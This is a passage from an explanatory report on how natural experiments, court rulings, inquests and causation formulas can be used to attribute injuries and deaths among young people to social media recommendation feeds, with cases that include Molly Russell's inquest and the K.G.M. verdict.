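Du and Renault took their festival instrument from a 2023 study of hate crime by Müller and Schwarz. Müller and Schwarz concluded that Twitter had contributed to a rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign, because the rise was larger in counties where the festival had led to more Twitter use. Du and Renault report that, across all US counties, a 1% increase in the number of people who joined Twitter in March 2007 was associated with a 0.52%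 increase in the number of Twitter users.

Comparing places suits this outcome because hate crime is mostly a spillover harm, which studies of individual users miss. But the number of recorded hate crimes depends on whether victims report them and whether police classify them as hate crimes. If people in counties with festival-goers became more willing to report hate crimes after 2015, recorded hate crimes would rise there even if attacks did not. Other researchers have used the same instrument to study elections, so a hidden difference between these counties and the rest could affect several findings.

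In an earlier study of Germany, published in 2021, Müller and Schwarz used local internet and Facebook outages as a natural experiment. Attacks on refugees rose more in areas with heavy Facebook use during weeks when anti-refugee posts were common, and outages weakened this link. An outage is a better instrument in one respect, because it removes the platform for a short time without changing the residents, their opinions or the local police. But like deactivating an account, it removes more than the ranking, including private groups where people might plan an attack.

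### Album releases and road deaths

Researchers can also use events that affect a whole country on one day, such as album releases. In *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026) studied the ten albums with the most first-day streams between 2017 and 2022. They reasoned that a big release gives millions of people a reason to handle their phones, some while driving, on a date unrelated to road conditions.

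The researchers used an event study to compare each release day with the ten days before and after. Record companies usually release albums on Fridays, when more people die on the roads than on a Tuesday. The researchers therefore adjusted for the day of the week, and the window always includes a neighbouring Friday. On release days, streams rose 43%, from 86.1 million a day to 123.3 million. Traffic deaths rose 15.1%, from 120.9 a day to 139.1, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 4.8 to 31.7 deaths a day.

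The team had no control group, so it relied on placebo tests, repeating the analysis a thousand times with ten ordinary Fridays chosen at random each time. Patel said on Freakonomics Radio's *Do Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny Have Blood on Their Hands?* (2026) that the real increase was larger than 98% to 99% of those in the placebo tests. The increase was greater among younger drivers, among people driving alone and in cars with built-in screens, and it didn't depend on alcohol. This pattern fits distraction better than release parties as an explanation for the increase.

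The 15% rise in traffic deaths is still large for its supposed cause. If the new album led an extra 5% of drivers to use their phones, their risk of a fatal crash would have to be four times normal to produce that rise. If it led only an extra 2% to do so, their risk would have to be 8.5 times normal. Jena, a co-author, said the effect was larger than he would have expected.

The team had also tested many other ideas. Jena mentioned that they had looked for extra road deaths when phones sound loud missing-child alerts, and found none. Testing many ideas makes a low p-value weaker evidence for the one that worked. A group that tests fifty false ideas has about a 40% chance of getting at least one result as strong as this one (p = 0.01).

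A producer at Freakonomics Radio used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to reproduce the result for 2017 to 2022 and then add data from 2023. With 2023 included, the increase was no longer significant. Jena confirmed that "the effect goes away." He explained that five of the ten biggest albums now came from 2023 and three of them had come out on consecutive Fridays, so the analysis was comparing release days with other release days. When the team used only albums whose windows didn't overlap, he said, the result was similar to the original.

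Overlap between release dates would hide a real effect, but it was not new in 2023. *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, quotes a reader who noticed that five of the original ten albums had also come out within ten days of another on the list. It also quotes a fuller re-analysis by Gaurav Sood, who estimated the extra deaths for individual albums.

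| Album | First-day streams (millions) | Extra deaths on release day |
|---|---|---|
| *The Tortured Poets Department* | 313 | −2 |
| *Midnights* | 185 | +5 |
| *Utopia* | 128 | +11 |
| *For All the Dogs* | 109 | −13 |
| *Her Loss* | 97 | +63 |
| *Cowboy Carter* | 76 | 0 |
| *Hit Me Hard and Soft* | 73 | +7 |
| *SOS* | 68 | +9 |
| *One Thing at a Time* | 52 | −2 |

*Midnights* and *Her Loss* belong to the original study. Sood tested the finding on the other seven albums, which averaged 1.4 extra deaths, compared with 22.8 for the original albums by Sood's method. No two of the seven came out within ten days of each other, so overlap among them can't explain the difference. The album with the most streams had no extra deaths, and *Her Loss* accounted for about a third of the original effect.

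Seven days is also a small sample. Chance moves a daily count of 120 deaths by about 11 in either direction, so the average change for the seven albums could be anywhere from roughly −7 to +10 deaths. A true effect of five to ten deaths would fit both the original study and the new albums, but no effect would fit the new albums just as well. Sood also objects that the researchers used days after the release as controls, but if people were still playing the album on those days, this would make the estimate too low.

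The version that *JAMA Network Open* published in August 2026 still covers 2017 to 2022. Leistner (2026) reports in Euronews that the researchers stress the study doesn't show that streaming caused the extra deaths. On the evidence so far, the 15% figure is probably much too high, and applying it to social media would be a mistake.

### Cheap calls after nine o'clock

An older study, *Driving under the (Cellular) Influence* (Bhargava and Pathania, 2013), used a sharper break in time. Between 2002 and 2005, many American phone plans made calls cheaper from 9 pm on weekdays. The study used records of calls that passed through several phone masts near a Californian city, which meant that the callers were moving. Calls by these drivers jumped by 7.2% at 9 pm on weekdays but not at weekends, when the price didn't change.

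Bhargava and Pathania then looked for a matching jump in crashes in California and eight other states. They compared the change at 9 pm with the change at the same hour in earlier years, before these plans were common, and found no increase. They calculated from the size of the jump in calls that using a phone could multiply the risk of a crash by at most 3.0, compared with 4.3 in an influential study of Toronto drivers.

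If 5% of drivers were on the phone just before nine, and phone use multiplied their risk by 4.3, a 7.2% rise in calls would increase all crashes by only 1%. Detecting such a small change takes a very large number of crash records, which is why the upper limit is as high as 3.0. A tripled risk would be serious, and Bhargava and Pathania don't claim to have shown that phones are safe. They suggest that drivers may slow down while they talk, or that a call may replace another distraction, such as a passenger.

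Talking on a phone is also a poor proxy for watching videos on one. Bhargava and Pathania cite a study that put cameras in 100 cars for a year and found that talking or listening on a phone multiplied crash risk by about 1.3, an increase that could be due to chance. Dialling multiplied it by 3.0. Glancing at a video is more like dialling, so the null result for calls in 2005 is weak evidence that feeds are safe for drivers in 2026. Neither the albums nor the calls involved a ranked feed, and both studies measure what happens when drivers use their phones more for any reason. To estimate a recommender's share of crashes, researchers would also have to know how much more drivers look at their phones because of the ranking.

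### Late nights on TikTok

Recommendation feeds might cause injuries by reducing sleep, since tired people have more accidents. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) used difference-in-differences to measure changes in screen time and sleep among nearly 7,000 Americans who installed TikTok on Android phones. Heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. The increase was greatest late at night. Heavy users also went to bed later and slept moderately less, while light users showed no change in screen time or sleep.

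The main threat is that people choose when to install an app. Someone who has just lost a job or started a school holiday may download TikTok and sleep badly, but would have stayed up late anyway. Sorting people by how much they used TikTok afterwards makes this worse, because those with empty evenings will end up among the heavy users. The researchers also inferred sleep from phone activity, so a person who used to read a book in bed and now watches videos for the same half hour would appear to have lost sleep even though they slept just as long.

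If the result holds, it comes closer to measuring the effect of ranking than the broadband studies do, because TikTok is hardly usable without a recommender. Kalra's experiment in India suggests a way to separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the app. Replacing personalised posts with random ones cut the time people spent on that platform by 35%. If personalised ranking accounted for the same share of TikTok's extra screen time, it would be responsible for about 77 of the 221 minutes. This is a rough illustration, because the 35% comes from another country and another app, and from a comparison with a random feed that no company would offer. Estimating the resulting injuries would also require knowing how much a little less sleep raises the risk of a crash or of self-harm.

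### Comparisons that bans make possible

A ban removes the access that a roll-out provides. Du and Renault list bans and age restrictions among the events researchers could use as natural experiments, and three recent ones would allow quite different comparisons.

India blocked TikTok at the end of June 2020. The ban covered the whole country at once, so the natural comparison is between districts where many people had used TikTok and districts where few had. The pandemic complicates this comparison because it was changing nearly every kind of injury in the same months, probably by different amounts in towns and villages. Instagram also launched its own short-video feature in India within weeks. If injuries didn't fall after the ban, that could mean that TikTok had done no harm, or that its users had found similar videos elsewhere.

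Albania blocked TikTok in March 2025, and neighbouring countries could serve as controls. But Albania has only about 2.4 million people, far too few for a study of rare injuries, and residents could use VPNs to get around the block.

Australia's age restriction offers the best comparison of the three. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media services have had to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Teenagers just below and just above the limit attend the same schools and use the same hospitals, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare 13- to 15-year-olds with 16- and 17-year-olds.

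As with the car thefts, records from earlier years could show whether injuries in the two groups had been following similar trends. The ban also slightly affects the older group, since a 16-year-old whose friends have lost their accounts has fewer people to film stunts with. Many younger children may keep their accounts. If only half of them lose access, the change in injuries will be about half of what it would have been under full compliance, so researchers would need to divide the measured change by the share who lost access.

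Such a study could detect smaller percentage changes in common injuries than in rare ones. Australia has about a million people aged 13 to 15. If one in 10,000 were hurt copying a stunt each year, there would be about 100 cases in the year before the restriction, and comparing that year with the next could reliably detect only a fall of about 40% or more. If one in 500 went to hospital because of self-harm each year, there would be about 2,000 cases, and the same comparison could detect a fall of about 9%. Both rates are invented, and the calculation ignores chance variation in the older group, but self-harm is clearly the better outcome to study.

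The restriction is also more informative than a complete ban because it forbids accounts but still lets children watch some public videos without logging in. The service then has much less information about the viewer with which to personalise. Children who keep watching this way still have the platform and its content but lose much of the personal ranking, which is close to the third of the four questions in the first section. But comparing them with children who stopped altogether would reintroduce the problem of choice, since the most determined viewers would be the ones who kept watching.

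### Changing access and changing the objective

The festival, the telephone exchanges, the outages and the bans change whether people can easily reach a platform or the internet, and the album releases and the cheap calls change how much people use their phones. None of them changes what a recommendation system optimizes for, so even a flawless study of them could not show how many of the injuries a different objective would have prevented.

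A natural experiment could help answer that if it changed the ranking but not access to the platform. Twitter's move away from a chronological feed in 2016 did this, although it concerns ranking in general. A change in the ranking weights would be more informative. An event study could look for a change in injuries around the date when X cut the weight of a reply, if the company disclosed that date. A change that reaches every user on the same day leaves no control group, so the most useful case would be a company changing its weights in some countries months before others, for reasons unrelated to the number of injuries there.

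## What courts and inquests have decided about cause

Population studies can estimate how many injuries a feed adds, but a court has to decide what happened to one person on the evidence available. Judges, juries and a coroner have ruled in cases about young people who were harmed after using ranked feeds. Many of these rulings decide only whether a lawsuit may go ahead. In a few cases, the court or coroner heard evidence and made findings about cause, under legal tests that don't require an estimate of the attributable fraction.

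### Three legal tests

The basic test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The test applies this counterfactual to one person. A boy hurt after his best friend sent him a stunt video would have been hurt under any ranking, so the ranking is not a but-for cause of his injury. An injury can have several but-for causes.

The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two apps show a girl the same stunt on the same evening, and she is hurt trying it. If either video alone would have led her to try it, removing just one app would not have prevented the injury, so neither counts as a but-for cause.

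California's courts use a broader test, which covers such cases. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's model jury instruction, defines a "substantial factor" as anything that a reasonable person would see as having helped to cause the harm. Its part must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, and judges leave it out when two causes were each enough to cause the harm on their own. The notes to the instruction quote a ruling that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" counts as a substantial factor.

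English coroners ask whether something contributed to a death more than minimally, negligibly or trivially. An inquest establishes who died, and when, where and how. It has no defendant, and the coroner may not legally word a conclusion so that it appears to settle anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

The Californian and English tests both combine two thresholds that people often confuse. The feed's contribution to the harm must be more than trivial, and the evidence must show that the feed more likely than not made that contribution. A jury that is 60% sure a feed made a girl's depression slightly worse should find that the feed was a cause, but a jury that is 40% sure the feed was entirely to blame should find that it wasn't.

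### Anderson and Nazario

Early in an American lawsuit, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the factual claims in the complaint are true and decides whether the plaintiff could win on them. At this stage, companies usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

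*Anderson v. TikTok* concerns Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting the Blackout Challenge, a choking game. Her mother alleges that TikTok's recommender put at least one video of the challenge on her For You page. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the federal Third Circuit appeals court revived it in August 2024.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), Judge Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the previous month, in which the Supreme Court had said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230, which protects companies from liability only for information that someone else provided.

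The ruling depends on how the girl came across the video. If she had found it by searching, Shwartz wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content than a promoter of it. The viewing history that TikTok gives users doesn't record whether they searched for a video or TikTok recommended it, so a family relying on that history might not be able to show which happened in their child's case.

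*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) agrees with the court's outcome but not its reasoning. McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, points out that the Supreme Court left open whether ranking for engagement is expression at all. Adding up predicted taps and viewing time is much less obviously a judgment about what people should see than removing racist posts is. McBrien also warns that calling such a system speech makes it harder for legislatures to regulate. The court could have used the simpler argument that the mother is suing over TikTok's own conduct in designing the system.

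Shwartz gave a partial answer by pointing to TikTok's concession that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*, and to the complaint's allegation that the algorithm also used age and other demographics. The concession makes the ruling narrower than it first appears, since another company might not make it.

Other courts may not follow the Third Circuit. Shwartz acknowledged that the Anderson ruling might depart from earlier decisions in seven other federal appeals courts. In July 2025 a New York appeals court declined to follow the ruling in lawsuits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, and said that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. Judge Matey, who sat on the Anderson panel, preferred to reason that Section 230 protects a company that hosts a video but not one that knowingly distributes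 and recommends a video it knows to be dangerous.

None of these opinions establishes why Nylah died. McBrien considers it "almost certain" that an engagement-maximizing algorithm repeatedly showed her Blackout Challenge videos, but the court relied on the complaint even for the claim that TikTok recommended one such video to her. The ruling sent the case back to the trial court, where her mother would still have to prove that the recommendation led to the death. TikTok then asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case.

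In June 2025, Justice Paul Goetz similarly allowed Norma Nazario to pursue claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence against Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over the subway-surfing death of her son Zackery (Stempel, *Meta, TikTok can be sued by mother of NYC teen killed*). She alleges that the companies addicted him to Instagram and TikTok and "goaded" him into riding on top of trains. Based on those allegations, Goetz found it plausible that the platforms had gone beyond neutral assistance and actively identified the users whom the content would affect most.

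Nazario found several subway-surfing videos on her son's accounts. They are evidence of his interest, but they don't show whether a recommender supplied them, a friend sent them or he searched for them. Goetz dismissed her claims against the transit authority, reasoning that Zackery should have known from common sense that subway surfing was dangerous. The remaining defendants could use the same reasoning to argue that his own decision caused his death. No verdict has been reported in either case.

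Several other rulings only allow claims to proceed. Massachusetts's highest court let the state's suit against Meta continue in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). In February, a federal judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims, which resemble those of more than 1,000 other districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

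### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in London in November 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found it likely that the material had "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". This was a finding of fact, unlike the ruling in *Anderson*, and it followed two weeks of evidence that included her account records and testimony from executives of Meta and Pinterest.

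In the last six months of her life, Molly liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. That is an average of 11 to 12 such posts a day.

These figures count only the posts Molly responded to. She must also have seen posts she scrolled past, so 2,100 is a minimum for her exposure to such material on Instagram. The 13% could be higher or lower than the share in her feed, depending on whether she was more likely to react to these posts than to others. Some of the 2,100 may have been supportive, since a post about depression isn't necessarily harmful.

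Walker wrote that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to binge periods and had selected some of the material without Molly asking for it. Pinterest had also emailed her suggestions of images about depression. This is better evidence about how recommendations might contribute to self-harm than an audit with artificial accounts, because it concerns the records and death of a real girl.

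The finding still doesn't show how much optimizing for engagement contributed. Molly was already depressed, which would have led her to look for such posts and made them more dangerous to her. Under the English test, Walker needed only to conclude that the material probably made more than a minimal contribution to her death. He didn't have to work out how many of the posts she would have seen in a chronological feed or one ranked by a different score.

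### The first jury verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her injuries included cutting and suicidal behaviour as well as anxiety, depression and distress about her appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, PBS News reports.

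Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in November 2025 to decide the case without a jury. Meta had argued that any harm to K.G.M. came from the posts she watched, and that infinite scroll, which keeps loading more posts, merely led her to them. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl replied that a feature can be a cause even if it does harm by driving someone to keep watching harmful content. She left the jury to decide whether infinite scroll was a cause in this case.

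The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. It asked the same about Meta's failure to warn of the danger. The jury answered yes to every question, and gave the same answers on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

#### What the experts and therapists said

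Lawyers divide the proof of cause in such cases into two parts: general causation, whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all, and specific causation, whether it did so in this plaintiff. Judge Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). One of them, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, had concluded that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, can contribute to addiction and to the kinds of harm K.G.M. described.

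Another psychiatrist, Anna Lembke, said that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now come in with social media addiction, according to California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*. The figure covers only teenagers who sought treatment, so, like a collection of case reports, it can't show how many users become ill or whether the apps made them ill.

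The evidence about K.G.M. herself was mixed. No doctor had diagnosed her with social media addiction, according to Fortune (2026). Victoria Burke, a therapist who worked with her in 2019, said that events on the platforms could "make or break her mood". Another therapist, who treated her for years, never concluded that Instagram or YouTube was a root cause, according to the Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026). Suberman, a third witness who had worked with her, thought social media had played "some part" but not the main one, according to California Insider's *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*.

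Suberman's answer fits the plaintiff's case, even though it sounds helpful to the companies, because the substantial factor test doesn't require a main cause. The therapists' silence is also weaker evidence than it appears. K.G.M. testified that she had never raised overuse with her doctors or therapists because she expected them to tell her to leave the platforms. Their notes would tend to omit social media for the same reason that a hospital record omits a stunt a boy is too embarrassed to mention, which is that the patient didn't report it.

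The strongest defence evidence came from a psychiatrist hired by the companies, who testified that K.G.M.'s problems came from trauma and genetics and that she would probably have had the same struggles without the platforms (Daily Journal, *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool*, 2026). If the jury had accepted this but-for argument, it should have found for the companies on cause. But no witness could observe what her childhood would have been like without Instagram, so each side's opinion rested on judgment.

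According to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), YouTube relied on usage records showing that K.G.M. had watched Shorts, its feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began. Such brief use makes Shorts an unlikely cause of serious harm. However, Shorts launched in 2020, when she was already in her teens, and the claim against YouTube also covered autoplay on ordinary videos, which she had been watching for years.

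#### The instruction that left out recommendations

The verdict is weaker evidence about ranking than most headlines implied. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the jury instructions excluded liability for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Kuhl gave this instruction because of Section 230. The jurors could hold the companies liable only for harm from other features of the design or operation, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

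The verdict therefore rests on a comparison between Instagram and a version with the same posts in the same order, but with a page that ends and videos that play only when tapped. This comparison matches none of the four questions about content, platform, personalised ranking and objective. The failure-to-warn finding has even less to do with ranking. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers, which is a claim about having no platform at all.

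Courts have also treated recommendations inconsistently. In *Anderson*, the court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendation, but the jury in K.G.M.'s trial couldn't hold anyone liable for recommending posts. A court following *Anderson* might have asked the jury directly about ranking.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate design from content in this way. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes a hypothetical Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying, with the same scroll, autoplay and recommendations. It argues that nobody would become addicted to this version, and that the features therefore do nothing without the content.

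The thought experiment shows that the harm requires engaging content, but it doesn't show that the features are unnecessary. Both the Kia videos and the cars' lack of immobilizers caused the thefts, even though the videos would have been little use to thieves if the cars had had immobilizers. The critics are right, however, that no evidence from K.G.M.'s life could measure what the features did alone, because she never used them without content.

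Calvert overstates the verdict in writing that the jury found the content was not what harmed her. The verdict forms contain no question on that point, and the jury's answers are consistent with the content, her home life and the design all having contributed.

#### Damages and appeals

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. These percentages divide the blame between the two companies and are not attributable fractions, because they leave no share for the plaintiff's home life or anything else.

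On 9 June, Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes Kuhl in its press release *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) as finding the evidence "sufficient to support" the jury's conclusion. Evidence can meet that standard even if another reasonable jury would have decided the other way.

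Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube also appealed, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Calvert expects Section 230 to be a key issue. If the companies win on that ground, the appeal court will have decided that the law barred the claim, not that the design did no harm.

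### New Mexico's two findings

New Mexico's case against Meta produced two decisions in 2026, only one of which was about cause. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a jury trial from February to March under the state's Unfair Practices Act, followed by a trial in May before a judge alone. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. That total is based on the number of unlawful practices and doesn't measure injuries.

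In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second part, concluding that Meta "is a cause of and has substantially contributed to" a public nuisance (MLex, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies*, 2026). Volack and Zahn report in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) that the features he considered included content recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The finding therefore comes closer to addressing the ranking than K.G.M.'s verdict does, and it covers young people across New Mexico.

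It considers the features together, so it doesn't give the recommender's share. The $567 million is the cost of five years of treatment and prevention, not an estimate of how many children Meta hurt. PPC Land (2026) reports that Biedscheid refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. He ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day, according to PBS News. Meta has said it will appeal.

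### Settlements and new lawsuits

A settlement ends a case without deciding what caused the injury. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle with dozens of states during a federal trial in Oakland, PBS News reports. The deal could cost $17.1 billion and would leave the individual injury cases unresolved, according to the Daily Journal. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the deal still needed the judge's approval. CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026) reports that Tennessee's jury trial against Meta also ended in a settlement, on 26 August.

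TikTok settled three young people's cases that month on confidential terms. TechSpot's *TikTok settles three addiction lawsuits as new case blames social media* (2026) reports around 3,300 similar suits in Los Angeles. With that many cases waiting, a company might pay to avoid a bad precedent even if it thought the plaintiff's evidence on cause was weak.

On 30 July, the families of four teenagers who died by suicide sued Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in Delaware. The teenagers were aged 13 to 18 and died between July 2024 and September 2025. The families allege that years of use led to addiction, severe loss of sleep, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to ABC News' *Social media companies sued over deaths of four teens* (2026). Filing the suit did not establish whether these allegations are true.

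The same article describes a Florida teenager who dropped a case against Meta in July without receiving any money. Meta had argued that he used Instagram and Facebook for only minutes a day and created most of his accounts after hiring a lawyer. A dropped case isn't a finding either, but this one illustrates how much can depend on usage records. The Daily Journal's *2 social media addiction plaintiffs will face platforms together* (2026) reports that Kuhl scheduled another trial for October 2026, with two plaintiffs jointly facing Meta, YouTube and Snapchat.

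### Who can see a dead child's feed

The companies hold the records that would show what a child was exposed to, and bereaved families have struggled to get them. Nearly five years passed between Molly Russell's death and the coroner's conclusion, partly because of delays in obtaining material from Meta.

Other parents have not been able to get such data. Ellen Roome, whose son Jools Sweeney died in 2022 aged 14, has campaigned for parents to have a right to it. In February 2025 she and three other British families sued TikTok in Delaware. They believe their children died attempting an online challenge and want to see what TikTok had shown the children. A TikTok executive told the BBC that the company might no longer have some of the data because of legal requirements on when to delete it.

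Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, a coroner can now ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to demand information from a platform about a dead child's use of it. That can include what the child encountered, how they interacted with it, and how they came to encounter it, including the role of algorithms. Hospital records, death certificates and donated viewing histories do not show how someone came to encounter the content.

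The power is useless if the company has already deleted the data, so the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets Ofcom order companies to preserve the records once a coroner has notified it of a child's death. In early 2026 the government promised to make preservation nearly automatic, so that it wouldn't depend on a coroner suspecting a link in time.

These rules would help most in cases like Molly's, where the recommender showed the material to the person who died. They would help less with a challenge that spread through a school, because they cover only the dead child's account, and a friend may have seen the video first. Even a complete record would list only what the recommender showed, so investigators would still need the company to re-run the ranking to learn what it would have shown under another objective.

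### Probability of causation

Suppose a family has the records and a good study of the risk. The natural way to connect them is the probability of causation, which is the chance that a particular person's injury would not have occurred without the exposure. The usual formula is:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose an exposure raises the relative risk (RR) to 1.5, so that 15 in every 100,000 exposed teenagers harm themselves in a year instead of 10. If nothing distinguishes the 15 cases, each has a 5 in 15 chance of being one of the five extra cases, which is the 33% from the formula.

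At a relative risk of 2, the exposure accounts for half the cases among exposed people, so the probability that it caused a given case is 50%. Above 2, it is more likely than not to be the cause, so some American courts have used 2 as a threshold. In 1995 the federal appeals court for California and other western states required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

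A girl's case would fail the threshold under the later version of the Spanish fibre-optic figures and easily pass it under the earlier one. The later version shows a rise of about 40% in girls' self-harm, which gives a 29% probability of causation, while the earlier version shows a rise of more than 300%, which gives a probability above 75%. Both versions measure the effect of fast internet rather than of a feed.

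The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in the late 1980s that the formula can understate the true probability. It counts only the extra cases, but an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have happened later without it. Suppose that over five years 20 of 1,000 unexposed girls harm themselves, compared with 24 of 1,000 exposed girls. The relative risk is 1.2, and the formula gives 4 in 24, or 17%. If the feed also brought forward 10 of the other 20 cases by a year, it contributed to 14 of the 24 cases, or 58%.

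The formula also fails if an exposure hurts some people and protects others. If the feed caused ten cases and prevented six by leading girls to supportive videos, the exposed group would still have 24 cases. The feed would have caused ten of them, or 42%, but the formula would still give 17%. If an injury is rare and only the relative risk is known, the probability that the exposure caused a given case could be anywhere from the formula's result to 100%.

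K.G.M.'s lawyer made a similar argument without the mathematics, saying that compulsive use had worsened her existing problems in a feedback loop. An exposure that worsens an existing illness adds no new diagnoses, so a study that counts diagnoses could find a relative risk of 1 even if the exposure had harmed many patients.

The objection is weaker for a brief craze. If a child broke both wrists when friends threw her through the air, and she let them do it only because of the craze, she probably wouldn't have been injured that way a year later without it. For stunts like that, most of the cases a feed causes should be ones that would never have happened otherwise, so the formula should be about right if the relative risk is accurate.

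That last condition is the hardest to meet. Greenland and Robins's argument that the formula gives a minimum holds only when the relative risk is unbiased. For the harmless video that thrill-seekers happened to watch, the misleading relative risk of 1.5 would give an apparent probability of causation of 33%. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that a feed probably didn't contribute to an injury, nor does a relative risk above 2 from a simple survey show that it probably did.

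## Assigning a share of an injury to the ranking objective

All of these formulas need a relative risk, and nobody has measured how much more often people get hurt under an engagement objective than under a different one. An investigator who wants a number anyway can build it from smaller quantities. For a stunt that viewers copy, the chain is:

injuries = viewers × chance that a viewer attempts the stunt × chance that an attempt injures someone

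A different ranking objective changes the number of viewers. If it leaves the two chances alone, then:

injuries attributable to the objective = (viewers under the engagement objective − viewers under the stated alternative) × attempt rate × injury rate

In an invented example, 100 million people watch a stunt video. One in 100,000 viewers attempts the stunt, and one in 50 attempts causes an injury, so there are 1,000 attempts and 20 injuries. If the alternative ranking would have shown the video to 40 million people, 8 injuries would have happened anyway, so the ranking objective accounts for the other 12, or 60%. If the alternative would have reached 90 million, the objective would account for 2.

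### How far off the answer could be

Suppose the investigator knows each input (the 60 million fewer viewers, the attempt rate and the injury rate) only to within a factor of three. Each true value could then be a third of the estimate or three times it. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to add their squares on a logarithmic scale:

combined factor = e^(√3 × ln 3) ≈ 6.7

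The 12 injuries could therefore be anything from about 2 to about 80. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the factor would be 27 and the range would be 0.4 to 324. (The high figures need a total audience above 100 million, which is possible if people repost the video and nobody counts the copies.)

An injury count would narrow this range a lot. If hospitals could establish that the stunt hurt 20 people, the attempt and injury rates would cancel out, and the investigator would need only the ratio of the two audiences. The Milk Crate Challenge, for example, probably led to between 250 and 850 emergency visits in the United States. If another ranking would have reached 40% as many people (an invented figure), the objective would account for between 150 and 510 of those visits.

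Researchers have measured parts of the chain from ranking to injury, but never for a dangerous stunt. Feed experiments show how a new ranking changes exposure to political posts. In India, Kalra's random feed cut views of toxic posts by 27%.

The nearest evidence for the attempt rate is Rollins's work on car thefts, in which the percentage increase in thefts was about two-thirds of the percentage increase in searches. If stunts followed the same pattern, cutting the audience from 100 million to 40 million would prevent about 9 of the 20 injuries instead of 12.

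The closest figure for the injury rate comes from Minneapolis, which had 11 crashes for every 100 stolen Kias and Hyundais. Stunts are harder to study because people who attempt them without getting hurt don't go to a hospital. Five of the 125 toy-gun videos on TikTok mentioned an injury, but that 4% rate among popular videos is a poor estimate of the risk per attempt.

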